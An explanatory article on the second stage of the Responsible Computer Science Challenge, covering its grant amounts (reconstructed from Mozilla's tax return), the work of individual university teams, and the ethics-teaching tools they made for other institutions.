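# The second stage of the Responsible Computer Science Challenge: grants to spread ethics teaching in computer science

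## What was the second stage meant to do?

The Responsible Computer Science Challenge is a grant competition that pays university teachers to put ethics into ordinary computer science courses. It began in the United States on 10 October 2018 with four funders. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the competition. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, had developed the idea in its Tech and Society Solutions Lab. The other two funders were Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, created by the founder of craigslist.

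Stage 1 of the competition paid teams of faculty to invent new teaching and try it on their own students. Stage 2, planned for summer 2020, offered more money to spread what those teams had built. The programme continued after both stages. MozillaWiki's *Foundation/Mozilla Education* records its renaming as the Responsible Computing Challenge in 2023, later grants in Kenya, India and South Africa, and a new group of US grantees in 2026.

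### Ethics inside the technical course

The funders started from the reach of software. In Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, the launch post, they pointed out that billions of people may use the code one programmer writes, and that code now influences what news people read, what data companies collect on them, and who gets parole, insurance or a housing loan. They held biased algorithms and broken recommendation engines responsible for radicalising users and for spreading racism and misinformation. This was the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and Nazerian (2018), in *New Competition Wants to Bring Ethics to Undergraduate Computer Science Classrooms*, placed the competition against that background. (Nazerian was writing for EdSurge, an education news site that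 counted Omidyar Network among its investors.)

Universities already taught ethics to some of these students, but the funders objected to teaching it separately from the rest of the degree. Kathy Pham, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow who co-led the Challenge, told Nazerian that ethics courses had existed for decades, but that for computer science majors they tended to be one-offs with little connection to their other courses. Paula Goldman of Omidyar Network thought optional courses did some harm because they taught students to see ethics as an afterthought. Thirty-five technology executives, founders and investors signed an open letter of support, published on Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge* page. They wanted students to take the human effects of code into account in their decisions from the first day of the degree.

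Their remedy was embedding, which means teaching ethics inside the technical courses that computer science students already take. The usual unit is a module, a self-contained lecture, exercise or assignment that an instructor can fit into an existing course. Washington University in St. Louis built one for its introductory course around cake cutting, the problem of dividing something between people so that nobody feels cheated. According to the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 review of the grants, students used cake cutting to study fairness in algorithms and a biased auction to study unfairness.

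An instructor at another college could, at least in principle, use an exercise as small as the cake-cutting one without redesigning a degree or hiring a philosopher. The funders needed the teaching to spread because Pham's stated aim was a change of culture "in Silicon Valley and beyond", which a handful of reformed departments would not produce.

Some doubted that teaching ethics would be enough, however widely it spread. *In an Era of Tech Regret*, a May 2019 piece of philanthropy journalism, judged the programme sensible as a long-term effort but called it "a gentle inoculation" compared with proposals to break up the large technology companies or create new regulators. It noted that corporate abuses had continued even though business schools had taught ethics for years. The Challenge's leaders presented it as one of many solutions needed.

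### Stage 1: seventeen pilots

Stage 1 offered up to $150,000 per team and Stage 2 up to $200,000, with a limit of $3.5 million for the whole competition. Professors could apply alone or with graduate students and teaching assistants, and their first proposals were due by 13 December 2018. They could change a syllabus, for instance by adding a reading or an exercise on ethics to every class meeting, or change how a course ran, for instance by bringing in teaching assistants from an ethics department. Yoav Schlesinger of Omidyar Network told Nazerian that the competition was looking for additions to existing courses, not new ones.

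An outside panel chose the winners using criteria that Omidyar Network and Mozilla wrote together. *Omidyar Network launches #ResponsibleCS Challenge*, a news release that the Computing Research Association reposted, described a panel of 20 people. However, 19 judges made the Stage 1 decision, after three weeks of deliberation.

Seventeen initiatives won grants. Omidyar Network gave the total as $2.47 million, an average of about $145,000 each, so most teams must have received close to the maximum. According to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*, the winners came from 13 states, and their computer science programmes ranged from 87 students to 3,650. One winner was a community college.

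Several teams proposed to change what students do in class. Georgia Tech planned role-playing games, including a simulated argument inside a company over the ethics of a technology such as facial recognition. Elsewhere, students would face "red teams", a term from security work for people who attack a system to find its weak points. These red teams would look for ways a student's project might harm society. Other teams proposed bringing philosophers and social scientists into computing classes or sending students out to work with local non-profits and government agencies. Columbia was writing an "ethical companion" to use alongside the ordinary textbook. The University at Buffalo wanted to add ethics teaching to each year of the degree, from a first-year seminar on how the internet works to the final project.

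The teams started from different points, and some already planned to spread their work as part of their pilots before Stage 2 existed. The Harvard Crimson (2019) reported that Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which pairs computer science faculty with philosophy graduate students, began in 2017 and had already reached a dozen courses. Harvard wanted the grant partly to expand its open-access materials. Bemidji State University in Minnesota proposed from the outset to run workshops for faculty at other institutions, and Santa Clara University planned to turn its modules into free online courses.

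Pham said in April 2019 that all 17 Stage 1 winners would release their materials and methods openly for others to adapt. A team that used a second grant only to put its slides on a website would therefore have been finishing work already expected of it in Stage 1.

### The rules for "spread and scale"

The organisers called the first round the "Concept Development and Pilot Stage" and the second the "Spread and Scale Stage". They do not seem to have defined "spread" or "scale". Mozilla hoped to see the coursework "scaled to colleges and universities across the country — and beyond", and Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised the call in 2018, also understood the purpose as helping pilots expand to other universities. The teams could read it more broadly. *Ethics Lab & Dept. of Computer Science receive Mozilla grant*, published by Georgetown's Ethics Lab when the university won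 its second grant, described partnerships with faculty across the country and an expansion of the work at Georgetown itself.

Those two kinds of growth are easy to confuse in the figures. A team can double its reach (the number of students taking a course that includes the funded material) by adding a large lecture course on its own campus, even if adoption (use of the material by instructors outside the team) stays at zero. The announcements include no target for either.

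The selection criteria come from second-hand accounts of the call. The Harvard Crimson reported that judges would make awards at the end of each stage based on criteria including feasibility, impact and scalability. Packt Hub's longer list adds the potential of the approach, its difference from existing solutions and whether it brought new perspectives to ethics. Neither account gives weights or describes the evidence a team would need from its pilot. Packt Hub gives one list for the whole competition, but scalability matters more in the second stage, and novelty is less suitable there because a team asking for money to spread its own work is no longer proposing something new. It is unclear how far the judges adjusted for this.

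The timetable is better documented. Mozilla promised to name the Stage 2 winners in summer 2020. Nazerian wrote that they would then have a year for their projects, and The Harvard Crimson gave spring 2021 as the end of the stage. At the launch, the funders expected to hand out all the prize money by July 2020, but Northeastern University's *Responsible Computer Science Challenge* page gives the period of the awards as December 2018 to April 2021. The later date could reflect a delay, or it could equally include the project year, since it matches the Crimson's date for the end of the stage.

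### How many teams would go on?

The funders' announcements differ on what the second stage was meant to do. Mozilla wrote, at the launch and again when it named the 17 winners, that Stage 2 would support "the most promising approaches" from Stage 1. Most outside observers took that to mean a second contest. Nazerian wrote that the judges would pick their favourites, Packt Hub referred to the best of the pilots, and *In an Era of Tech Regret* predicted that "a smaller number" of teams would get another $200,000 each.

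Omidyar Network's announcement of the same 17 grants is ambiguous about who would receive more money. It said that the winners "will then go on to participate in Stage II" for continued funding of up to $200,000, which could mean all of them would be funded. The sentence ends with the familiar phrase about the most promising approaches, though, so it may just be loosely written. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard would proceed to Stage 2, where it would have the opportunity to receive the extra $200,000. This suggests that every team might have moved forward as a candidate, with the judges then deciding which ones to fund.

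The funders could not have given all 17 teams the maximum grant of $200,000, which would have cost $3.4 million. They had committed $2.47 million of the $3.5 million budget to Stage 1, leaving about $1.03 million. That could cover five grants of $200,000, or about $60,000 for each team if all 17 shared it equally. Because $200,000 was only an upper limit, the funders could also choose anything in between. The Mozilla Foundation later said it had awarded $3.5 million between 2018 and 2021. If that figure is exact, the second round came to about $1.03 million.

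The published rules gave a team planning its second year no way of telling how large a grant to expect. A grant of $200,000 might pay for staff and a programme of workshops, while $60,000 would buy much less.

### The teams in July 2020

The teams had little time to test their pilots. When they first met, in San Francisco in July 2019, they were still preparing to teach. The Mozilla Foundation (2019) listed spreading and scaling the work with international partners as a possible topic for the day, but the four working groups that formed worked on other subjects, such as classroom activities and how to define fairness.

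By the second meeting, in London that October, many of the teams had begun teaching. They told the Mozilla Foundation (2019) that they lacked time to make the changes, that colleagues needed convincing before they would allow new content in their classes, and that legal processes and research ethics boards were among the obstacles. They also repeatedly discussed the need to decide what students should learn from the new material and to find ways to assess it. Judges were due to weigh the impact of the pilots in less than a year. Faculty were already struggling to persuade colleagues in their own departments, and in the next stage they would have to persuade people they did not know.

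The COVID-19 pandemic was a burden for most teams, though some turned it into teaching material, as Georgetown did with an exercise on the trade-offs in contact-tracing apps. In July 2020 Mozilla held a third meeting, where 19 institutions each had three minutes to report their successes and difficulties. (These were the same 17 teams, with Brown and Haverford, partners in the University of Utah's project, counted separately.) The Mozilla Foundation wrote that many of the updates concerned the pandemic's effects on research, on the ability to meet and collaborate, and on the support that students needed. Some institutions were putting well-being and basic educational needs first. The foundation's summary does not break this down by team, so it is hard to say how many pilots had stalled and how many had only moved online.

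Apryl Williams, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, gave the opening keynote on race in the classroom. It presented research on who majors in computer science, by race and gender, and on how confident different students feel that they can stay in the subject. Williams wanted faculty to lead discussions of race rather than leave that work to students of colour. The advice included writing racial equity into the syllabus's code of conduct, looking for ways to reduce bias in grading, and inviting guest lecturers of colour and paying them properly. The 2018 launch post had dealt mainly with the harm that graduates' software might do to the public. Williams widened the brief somewhat by asking how computing departments treated their current students.

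The meeting's agenda included the work ahead. By then, Mozilla had launched an international community of practice for teachers outside the grant. A public showcase of the teams' methods was planned but had no date. The foundation's account doesn't list any Stage 2 winners, although they were due that same summer. Georgetown's announcement of "renewed support from Mozilla" confirms that the second round went ahead.

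## Which teams continued, and what did they do with the money?

Sixteen of the 17 Stage 1 teams appear to have received a second grant, and nearly all of those grants were between $53,000 and $65,000. The funders do not seem to have published a list of Stage 2 winners. The best substitute is Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), a public tax return that lists a US non-profit's larger grants by recipient and amount. It lists 32 grants to US organisations for 2021, 17 of them with the stated purpose "Responsible Computer Science".

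Other sources back up three of the entries in the tax return. Allegheny College, a small liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, announced a second Mozilla grant of $64,800, the same amount as in the return. Georgetown Ethics Lab mentioned renewed support "in the second stage" but gave no amount. The Mozilla Foundation's November 2022 review of the grants referred to Santa Clara University's work over "both stages". The tax return is the only evidence for the other teams.

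| Team | Amount listed for 2021 | Source besides the tax return |
|---|---|---|
| University of Utah, with Brown and Haverford | $162,000 | none found |
| Allegheny College | $64,800 | Allegheny College |
| Bowdoin College, with Colby | $64,800 | none found |
| Georgetown University | $64,800 | Georgetown Ethics Lab |
| University of California, Berkeley | $64,800 | none found |
| University of Maryland, Baltimore County | $64,800 | none found |
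| Bemidji State University | $54,000 | none found |
| Columbia University | $54,000 | none found |
| Georgia Tech, with Georgia State | $54,000 | none found |
| Harvard University | $54,000 | none found |
| Miami Dade College | $54,000 | none found |
| Santa Clara University | $54,000 | Mozilla Foundation |
| University at Buffalo | $54,000 | none found |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $54,000 | none found |
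| Northeastern University | $53,866 | none found |
| University of Colorado Boulder | $53,538 | none found |
| Spelman College (not a Stage 1 winner) | $50,000 | none found |
| University of California, Davis | no entry | none found |

### Many small grants

The name "Stage 2" does not appear in the return, so linking these payments to the second round is an inference, though a strong one. Without Spelman's, the payments total $1,025,404, which rounds to the $1.03 million left in the budget after Stage 1.

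The payments were probably not late instalments of the Stage 1 grants. Allegheny's cannot have been, because it counted the $64,800 separately from its first grant of $144,252. The foundation's yearly totals make late instalments unlikely for the other teams too. Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a funder profile built from tax returns, reports that the foundation gave $3.14 million in 2019, enough to cover all of Stage 1, and only about $900,000 in 2020. The profile does not name the 2020 recipients, so a few Challenge payments could still have been made that year.

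The return shows that the funders spread the money widely. No team received the $200,000 maximum in 2021, and only one of the original 17 is missing from it. Allegheny's grant alone would have suggested this, since the remaining budget could pay for about sixteen grants of that size, but the funders could also have given four teams the maximum and divided the rest among three more.

Mozilla had promised to support "the most promising approaches", but the funders seem to have renewed almost every team, in most cases with grants between a third and a half the size of the average first grant. A second grant is therefore weak evidence that the judges thought a pilot was among the best.

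The organisers may still have ranked the teams in some way. The two main grant sizes were $54,000 and $64,800, a difference of exactly 20 per cent. Five teams received the larger sum, which could reflect a judgement about their pilots or an allowance for university overheads. Northeastern and Colorado received slightly less than $54,000, perhaps because they submitted budgets just below a limit.

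Utah's $162,000 is three times $54,000. Its team included faculty at Brown and Haverford, so Utah probably received three shares and passed two on. If so, the funders did not apply the same rule to every team, because the return lists only one grant for Bowdoin's project with Colby and one for Georgia Tech's with Georgia State.

The date also suggests that the round ran past its planned end in spring 2021. The return doesn't list months, and the funders may have chosen the teams in 2020 and paid them later. But Northeastern University's closing date of April 2021 for the awards is consistent with payments early that year, and a one-year project starting then would have run into 2022. Mozilla brought the grantees together to present their results in November 2022.

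### UC Davis and the number of participants

UC Davis, the only Stage 1 winner without an entry in the return, is also missing from the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 review. That absence alone would show very little, because the review was a summary of achievements written after a meeting of grantees, and it might have left out a team whose staff had moved on or whose pilot had ended early.

The tax return is better evidence that UC Davis received no second grant. The payments to the other sixteen teams leave less than $10,000 of the original budget, far short of another $54,000. This doesn't show that the funders refused UC Davis, which may not have applied or may have withdrawn during the pandemic. If $3.5 million was a round figure, the funders could also have paid UC Davis in a different year.

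Spelman, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, received $50,000 under the same heading, but it was not in the first cohort, and the 2022 review does not describe any work there. Its grant does not match either of the two standard sums, and including it would push the Challenge's total above $3.5 million. The grant may have paid for something other than a Stage 2 project.

These unresolved details affect the count of participating institutions, which published accounts put at 17, 18 or 19. Seventeen is the number of Stage 1 grants, but Miami Dade College's *Mozilla Responsible Computer Science Challenge* gives it as the number of institutions, which leaves out the partners. Mozilla reached 19 in July 2020 by counting Brown and Haverford separately from Utah, and Mozilla Foundation's 2023 call for applications, *10 U.S. based institutions of higher education will be awarded*, gives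 the same figure. That count omits Colby, although Mozilla Foundation's French-language page for the programme's teaching handbook, *Manuel du Responsible Computer Science Challenge*, names Colby as a contributor. Adding Colby and Georgia State would bring the total to 21.

Allegheny's count of 18 is harder to explain. The college described itself as one of 18 institutions, and Janyl Jumadinova, a computer scientist on its team, spoke of working with 17 other schools. The 18 could be the original 17 plus Spelman, or Mozilla's 19 without UC Davis, or someone may have misread "17 winners" as 17 other schools. The tax return also lists 17 recipients, but it includes Spelman and leaves out UC Davis.

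### Allegheny: student staff, then a studio

Allegheny College's account of its second grant lets us roughly separate the two rounds of spending. The computer science department launched its Ethical Computer Science Initiative in fall 2020, when Stage 2 should already have been under way. By the time it announced the second grant, the college had hired dozens of students, including 38 technical leaders, who helped classmates with technical problems in lab sessions, and 17 "ethics technical leaders". One of the ethics technical leaders, Christian Lussier, had built a project on the harm that algorithms can do when they are based on mistaken assumptions.

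The department had also invited speakers, held informal online sessions with students, and bought audio and video equipment for a production studio. The college did not assign these costs to one grant or the other. But it had only just received the $64,800, so the first grant must have paid for most of them.

With the second grant, the team planned to keep working ethical issues into Allegheny's own courses, especially the introductory ones. Oliver Bonham-Carter, who led the project, also expected to spend "a large portion of our effort in Phase Two" on digital media to accompany the course materials. The team planned websites, course repositories, YouTube videos, podcasts and live-streamed events for computing teachers and students beyond the college. The studio was therefore meant for the second phase, though the department had probably bought it with money from the first.

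The team seems to have carried out much of the plan. By November 2022, according to the Mozilla Foundation, it had launched *ethiCS*, a podcast and video series on ethical issues in computing. It had also built Proactive Programmers, a website that guides students through software projects on data abstraction and discrete structures, two standard topics in the degree. The students had produced three open-source software tools. The foundation did not mention any live-streamed events or say which grant had paid for each product.

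### Georgetown: trying the exercises elsewhere

At Georgetown, the computer science department works with the Ethics Lab, a university centre whose staff include philosophers and designers. In the first stage, the two groups wrote and taught exercises together for three undergraduate courses. The exercises' subjects included algorithmic bias, data privacy and the ethics of how people interact with computers.

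For the second stage, Georgetown Ethics Lab planned to have faculty at other universities help "test and refine" the curriculum. An exercise may work well when its designers are present but fail when a computer scientist leads the discussion without a philosopher's help. Trials at other universities could reveal such problems while the team still had money to fix them.

The 2022 review does not name any partner university for Georgetown, so it is unclear how far the trials went. The results it describes are mostly on Georgetown's own campus, where the collaboration led to three new undergraduate programmes in technology, ethics and society. Teaching also continued there: the Ethics Lab had counted just over 200 students in the first stage, and the review put the total at nearly 400. The team published one exercise, on inclusive design, on the lab's website.

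### Santa Clara: helping hesitant colleagues

Santa Clara kept the fullest public log of its first grant, *What We Are Doing with #EthicalCS at Santa Clara University* (2019). The university's ethics institute, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, last updated it on 18 June 2020, so all the work it reports as finished predates Stage 2.

Students in an applied cryptography course used the centre's framework for ethical decisions to judge the security and privacy practices of the video-call company Zoom, and had to put themselves in the decision-makers' place. In data science, Sukanya Manna split projects on subjects such as algorithmic bias into small pieces and tied each one to the technical material for that part of the course, so students could think about ethics without taking on a separate topic. The team also added a prize for ethical analysis to the university's annual hackathon,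 which drew more than 150 people that year. To compete for it, teams had to identify who their project might harm and how to prevent it.

In its 2022 review, the Mozilla Foundation focused mostly on how Santa Clara's grant team worked with faculty. Some faculty had been experimenting with ethics teaching for years, while others were keen but felt they lacked the expertise. The team helped the two groups learn from each other and worked out what students should gain from each course.

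This role began under the first grant. In December 2019 the team invited science and engineering faculty to a lunch, where they discussed ideas including a more systematic approach and a pool of resources from many universities. Around the same time Shannon Vallor, a philosopher on the steering committee, drafted ten possible learning outcomes, including recognising an ethical issue in computing work and identifying design choices that would raise or lower the risk. The second grant may have let the team continue these conversations, but the review covers both stages together, so there is no way to tell what the extra $54,000 added.

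The same problem applies to Santa Clara's materials for outsiders. In January 2020, Irina Raicu, who directs the Markkula Center's internet ethics programme, promised in *Integrating Ethics into Undergraduate Computer Science Education* (Raicu, 2020) to share the team's resources with any interested educators. By June the team was planning a "MOOC-lite", a cut-down version of a massive open online course, for release that fall. It would give computer science faculty around the world a basic orientation in applied ethics and explain the vocabulary. The course would include videos, a case to discuss, a list of resources, and surveys before and after.

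By 2022 Santa Clara had gathered its existing teaching resources on a page called "Embedding Ethics into Computing Curricula: Resources and Suggestions". The page may have grown out of the MOOC-lite or replaced it, but neither the university's earlier plans nor Mozilla's review connects the two.

The review describes what the other thirteen teams achieved without separating the results by stage. The Mozilla Foundation probably has this information, since it stated in its tax return that it keeps grant proposals, signed agreements and reports from grantees. Those files should show what each team promised to do with its second grant and what it later said it had done.

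### Small renewals after Stage 2

In the programme's next US round, Mozilla again offered larger first grants and then made smaller renewals. The 2023 call offered ten institutions up to $150,000 each, the same ceiling as Stage 1. Grantable's list of the foundation's 2024 grants includes five of $49,000 each for "Renewal of Responsible Computing Challenge". They went to Howard University, Prairie View A&M University, Stillman College, the University of Washington and Winston-Salem State University's foundation. These renewals were slightly smaller than the standard 2021 grant of $54,000.

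Stage 2 is easy to confuse with the later grants, which belong to a different cohort. Mozilla called the 2023 competition its "second call", and Prairie View refers to its renewal as "phase two", the term Allegheny had used for Stage 2.

Prairie View, a historically Black university in Texas, announced its grant of nearly $50,000 in June 2025. This is probably the $49,000 grant in the 2024 list, although the university announced it several months after that tax year ended. McGinty (2025), writing for the university, described a project on computing and rural communities, led by the historian Marco Robinson. The team had collected data on the problems those communities face in the project's first phase. It would now design a prototype app to address some of them.

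The renewal would also support a new core course on responsible computing and the ethical use of AI, open to students in computer science, the humanities and the social sciences. An ethicist from the philosophy department would work with computer science faculty on modules for a set of linked courses. McGinty did not mention any plan to share the modules with other universities.

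## What was made for other institutions to use?

The Challenge's teams made exercises, a film archive, a workshop and a shared handbook for instructors who borrow ethics material from other universities. These instructors have to find out whether an exercise fits their course, how much class time it takes and whether someone with no training in ethics can teach it. Bemidji State University also produced a guide to other people's exercises that addresses these questions.

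The published accounts of these tools credit the Challenge as a whole and don't mention Stage 2. Dates are usually the only clue to which grant funded which tool.

### Bemidji State's guide to modules

Bemidji State University used its Challenge funding to have a panel evaluate more than 40 modules. The eight evaluators included Marty Wolf and Colleen Greer from Bemidji's team. They wanted to make instructors more confident about adopting a module and wrote especially for faculty who had never taught the subject.

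The panel set out six groups of criteria in Bemidji State University's *Module Evaluation Criteria* (2022). Reviewers first identified the courses a module would suit, using the topic headings in a 2013 guide to the computing curriculum. They then considered what an instructor would need to know, read and assemble beforehand, and what preparation students would need. They also checked how much class time the module would add and whether it came with a rubric and advice on interpreting the results.

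The last and longest group concerns the content. Reviewers considered whose voices were central, whether students had to make technical decisions or write code, and how much ethical or social theory they had to learn. They also checked whether a module steered students away from "solutionism", the habit of assuming technology can simply fix social problems.

The results are short written assessments, not scores. One of them, Bemidji State University's *Self-driving Buses* (2022), covers a Georgia Tech role-play in which students decide whether a city should try driverless buses. The reviewers thought it would suit a course in networking, computer vision or cybersecurity, but warned that an instructor would need up to two hours for it. They suggested adding readings or videos on disability and how neighbourhoods work. They also thought a background in ethical frameworks, or in diversity and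 equity, would help the instructor, who has to lead the discussion actively.

The reviewers recommended the role-play mainly for the later years of a degree and expected it to resonate most in cities. Students would do best if they had already taken one course in computer science and another in philosophy or a social science. The role-play came with a grading guideline, but instructors would have to work out how to interpret the results.

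That teacher might prefer the two-hour lab that Nias and Wolf (2022) reviewed in *Developers as Decision Makers* for the panel. Students practise "if statements", which make a program act only when a condition holds, on a problem about housing insecurity. The lab needs very little preparation and comes with detailed notes for instructors and teaching assistants. Nias and Wolf recommended it to instructors just starting to lead discussions of this kind.

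The panel also criticized Bemidji's own module on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's theory of how people interact with technology. In Bemidji State University's *Ethical Design and the Philosophy of Technology* (2022), the reviewers praised the module as ready to use in a course but found the instructor's guide conceptually dense. They also objected that it promoted a single white male philosopher and arguably reinforced Silicon Valley's myth of the visionary genius. Instructors would have to devise their own way to grade the work. Wolf was one of the two lead reviewers, so these criticisms are a reassuring sign that the panel did not simply advertise the team's products.

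The second grant probably paid for at least some of these evaluations, since Bemidji dates them to December 2021 and received $54,000 from Mozilla that year. Helping instructors choose among existing modules also fits the purpose of a "Spread and Scale Stage" better than writing new ones would.

### A workshop for two departments

Bemidji's other main tool is a workshop that other universities can run for themselves. It needs two leaders, one from computer science and one from the humanities or social sciences, and participants from both sides. Bemidji State University's *Workshop Outline* (2022) divides it into five steps:

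1. Before they meet, participants write about their worldview, their approach to teaching and how they understand computing.
2. The leaders present research on these subjects and act out a disagreement. Wolf and Greer had found that computing faculty often took a narrow view of ethics, for instance as a matter of plagiarism. In the sample scene, a colleague responds to that view by asking why the other relies on exams to judge students.
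3. The humanities and social science faculty open the discussion, and the computer scientists reflect on the later effects of software. Each participant brings a substantial project from their own teaching.
4. The group studies Proactive CARE, a framework from the ethics committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. Bemidji turned it into a template for adding ethical reflection to almost any programming assignment.
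5. Each pair takes a topic, lecture or assignment that the computer scientist has already taught and rewrites it to include an ethical or social issue.

The fifth step is the most practical part of the design because participants work on material already in a course. Bemidji State University's *Adding Responsible CS to a Programming Assignment* (2022) also provides two rubrics with the template, one for students new to this kind of reflection and one for those who have done it in several courses.

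However, the workshop relies on humanities and social science colleagues who already teach a substantial project related to computing, and a small college may not have any. The outline gives no running time, and it has the words "Link doc here" in place of a link to the short review of critical pedagogy it recommends.

Bemidji had already proposed workshops for outside faculty in its Stage 1 application, before the second grant. The outline went online in May 2022 and credits only the Challenge. Bemidji State University's *Workshop Materials* asks anyone who uses the workshop to email Wolf so that the team can track its impact.

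### Georgia Tech's role-plays

The bus role-play in *Role Play Scenario* (Borenstein, Meng and colleagues, 2019) starts with a company's offer to run self-driving public buses in a city's downtown for a year. The buses would share roads with other traffic and would not need a driver on board. The company puts the cost of each bus at $1 million to $1.5 million a year but promises that the fleet will soon save money, partly because the city would no longer pay drivers.

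City officials like the idea. They want fewer private cars on the road, and the company has assured them that the buses would reduce accidents. Planners also think lighter traffic could draw businesses and tourists downtown. A federal grant might help pay for the vehicles, but the city must first consult the public through a committee of people with a stake in the decision.

The students play the members of this committee, including company representatives with expertise in computer science. They receive some perspectives for their roles, do outside reading, and then meet to decide whether to recommend the trial. The city officials have to put the public's interest first, even though the economic benefits attract them. The students have plenty to argue about, since the company would save money by eliminating the drivers' jobs.

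Mozilla Foundation's *Role Play* recommends at least two hours for the activity. Instructors can fit it into one class if they hand out the scenario and assign roles beforehand. Miami Dade College has a similar exercise on a police department's use of facial recognition. At the end, groups can explain how much their knowledge of computer science affected the decision.

Georgia Tech also planned to use its first grant for a fellows programme that would train undergraduate teaching assistants and lecturers to build ethics into a lecture (Georgia Tech, *Ellen Zegura Receives Mozilla Grant to Teach Social Responsibility in Computing*, 2019). The project's leader, Ellen Zegura, intended to film computing faculty discussing ethical considerations in their own work, for students to watch in class. It is unclear whether the university released any of the training materials for others to use.

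The 2019 date puts the bus scenario in Stage 1. The CV of Borenstein, who co-led the project, lists one Mozilla award of $150,000, running from May 2019 to October 2022. It doesn't list the $54,000 that Mozilla reported paying Georgia Tech in 2021, although the late end date would fit a project extended by a second grant.

### Stories and algorithms

Bowdoin and Colby designed their website, Computing Ethics Narratives, to take up less class time. It gives instructors stories to start a discussion with. According to Porter, in *Considering the “Why” and Not Just the “How” of Computer Science*, it offers hundreds of items, from academic articles and podcasts to clips from *Metropolis*, *Blade Runner* and *Black Mirror*. An instructor covering predictive policing, for example, can find guidance on the subject and a pointer to a relevant clip.

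The team sorted the archive by technology and type of story, such as government surveillance or telemedicine, according to Computing Ethics Narratives' *About the Team*. The archive also holds teaching resources and course units. Registered users can search Kinolab, a collection of film and television clips. Allison Cooper, a cinema scholar on the team, directs Kinolab. A short clip would fit into almost any lecture, though the instructor would still have to lead the discussion afterwards.

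The website launched in December 2021, after two and a half years of work. Mozilla gave Bowdoin $64,800 that year, which may have helped the team finish, but neither Porter nor the project's page mentions a second grant.

Haverford, Utah and Brown put ethics into assignments on data structures and algorithms. Their website, Responsible Problem Solving, includes one for a second programming course in Java. Students watch two short videos and read "Machine Bias", an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that courts use to predict reoffending. They then write a program that organises data on the subject, which teaches them about objects and classes, two basic ideas in Java. Instructors get a cleaned data set and an editable copy of the assignment.

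Other assignments teach binary trees with polling data and have students estimate the carbon emissions of their code. One uses sorting and hash tables (which allow fast lookup of records) to find duplicate entries in voter rolls. Several follow the chapters of *Algorithm Design*, a textbook by Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos, so instructors who use the book can see where each belongs.

At least one of these assignments, reviewed by Bemidji State University's panel, is better developed on the technical side than on the ethical side. Students design an algorithm to decide which classes should move online to limit the spread of disease, then write a "Human Impact Analysis" of the result. The reviewers warned in Bemidji's *COVID Scheduling Problem* (2022) that instructors would need to research the ethical issues themselves and write their own criteria for grading the analysis.

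The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler already described the work on voter rolls, risk assessment and carbon emissions in Haverford College's *Integrating Ethics Into Computing Curricula*, published in 2021. Much of that work therefore probably comes from Stage 1. Utah's $162,000 was the largest payment in the 2021 tax return, but no source links any of the assignments to that payment.

### The shared channels

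The Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook is a handbook for people trying to change a department's teaching. It grew out of a task force that the teams set up in October 2019, and the Mozilla Foundation released it in 2021 with contributions from more than thirty authors. Each of its twenty sections has key questions, checklists and examples from the contributors' own institutions. The sections cover issues that can't be settled within a single module, such as accreditation and how this work counts towards tenure.

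In the handbook's section on resistance, listed in Mozilla Foundation's *Curriculum Library*, Allegheny reported that a vocal group of students thought the themes were irrelevant to their careers. The handbook also warns that teaching assistants who know a course well may be unprepared for this material. Mozilla Foundation's *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook* suggests recruiting students from philosophy, the humanities or communication to help.

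The Playbook draws on the first two years of what Mozilla then called a three-year Challenge, so most of its lessons must come from Stage 1. Three of its contributors were from UC Davis, apparently the only original team not to receive a second grant.

The curriculum library collects exercises from across the Challenge, including Washington University's cake-cutting module, Santa Clara's case study on online meetings, and Colorado's *Black Mirror* writers' room. According to the Mozilla Foundation, participants in the writers' room invent an episode about where a troubling technology might lead, then discuss what could prevent that future.

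Mozilla also started the Global Community of Practice in 2019, partly to continue the work after the Challenge. It is open to people from industry and from disciplines outside computing, and the Mozilla Foundation promises members opportunities to collaborate, along with occasional talks and events. In July 2021 Mozilla held a public summit whose breakout sessions covered many of the Playbook's subjects, including how to choose courses and manage resistance. Mozilla describes the Playbook and the community as products of the Challenge but does not say which stage produced them.

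### What an adopter has to supply

| Tool | Class time | What the adopter must add | Latest date found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemidji evaluations | none | time to read and choose | August 2026 |
| Bemidji workshop | none; takes faculty time | two leaders and faculty from both sides | July 2026 |
| Georgia Tech bus role-play | about two hours, or one class with preparation | an active discussion leader; ethics background helps | July 2026 (Mozilla's summary) |
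| Computing Ethics Narratives | flexible | a choice of stories and a discussion | December 2025 (team page) |
| Responsible Problem Solving | varies; mostly assignments | for some, background reading and grading criteria | January 2026 |
| Playbook and library | depends on the material | adaptation to local courses and staff | August 2026 |
| Community of Practice | none | time to take part | June 2026 (sign-up page) |

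Most of these tools were still online in 2026 but showed little sign of upkeep. Bemidji last edited its evaluations and workshop outline in February 2023. Several entries in Mozilla's library date from September 2023. The description of one Bemidji module starts with text from the university's website menu, apparently copied by accident. It is unclear whether the full bus activity on Georgia Tech's site or the searchable archive of narratives still works, or how active the Community of Practice is.

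None of the classroom materials requires an outside ethicist, though several would be easier to teach with one. The easiest material to borrow may also be the least integrated into a course. In slides from 2025, the University at Buffalo noted that an outside expert can write a self-contained module, but that it remains somewhat disconnected from the course. A module tied closely to the course needs the instructor's help to develop. The funders had objected to ethics classes that stood apart from the technical degree, and a borrowed two-hour session can have the same weakness. The algorithms assignments mostly avoid this problem because students learn a required technique from them, but instructors may have to supply more of the ethics themselves.

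## Did other institutions adopt the teaching?

Some institutions outside the Challenge adopted a team's teaching, but no source attributes any of these cases to a second grant. The best-documented cases are universities that followed Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which began before the Challenge.

Most claims that the teaching spread come from the Mozilla Foundation's November 2022 review, and they describe different outcomes. Some universities continued the teaching after the grant. Some teams took it to a partner or to another campus of their own university. Only a few claims describe adoption by an institution with no earlier tie to the team, which was the most important outcome for a "Spread and Scale Stage".

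### Teaching that outlasted the grant

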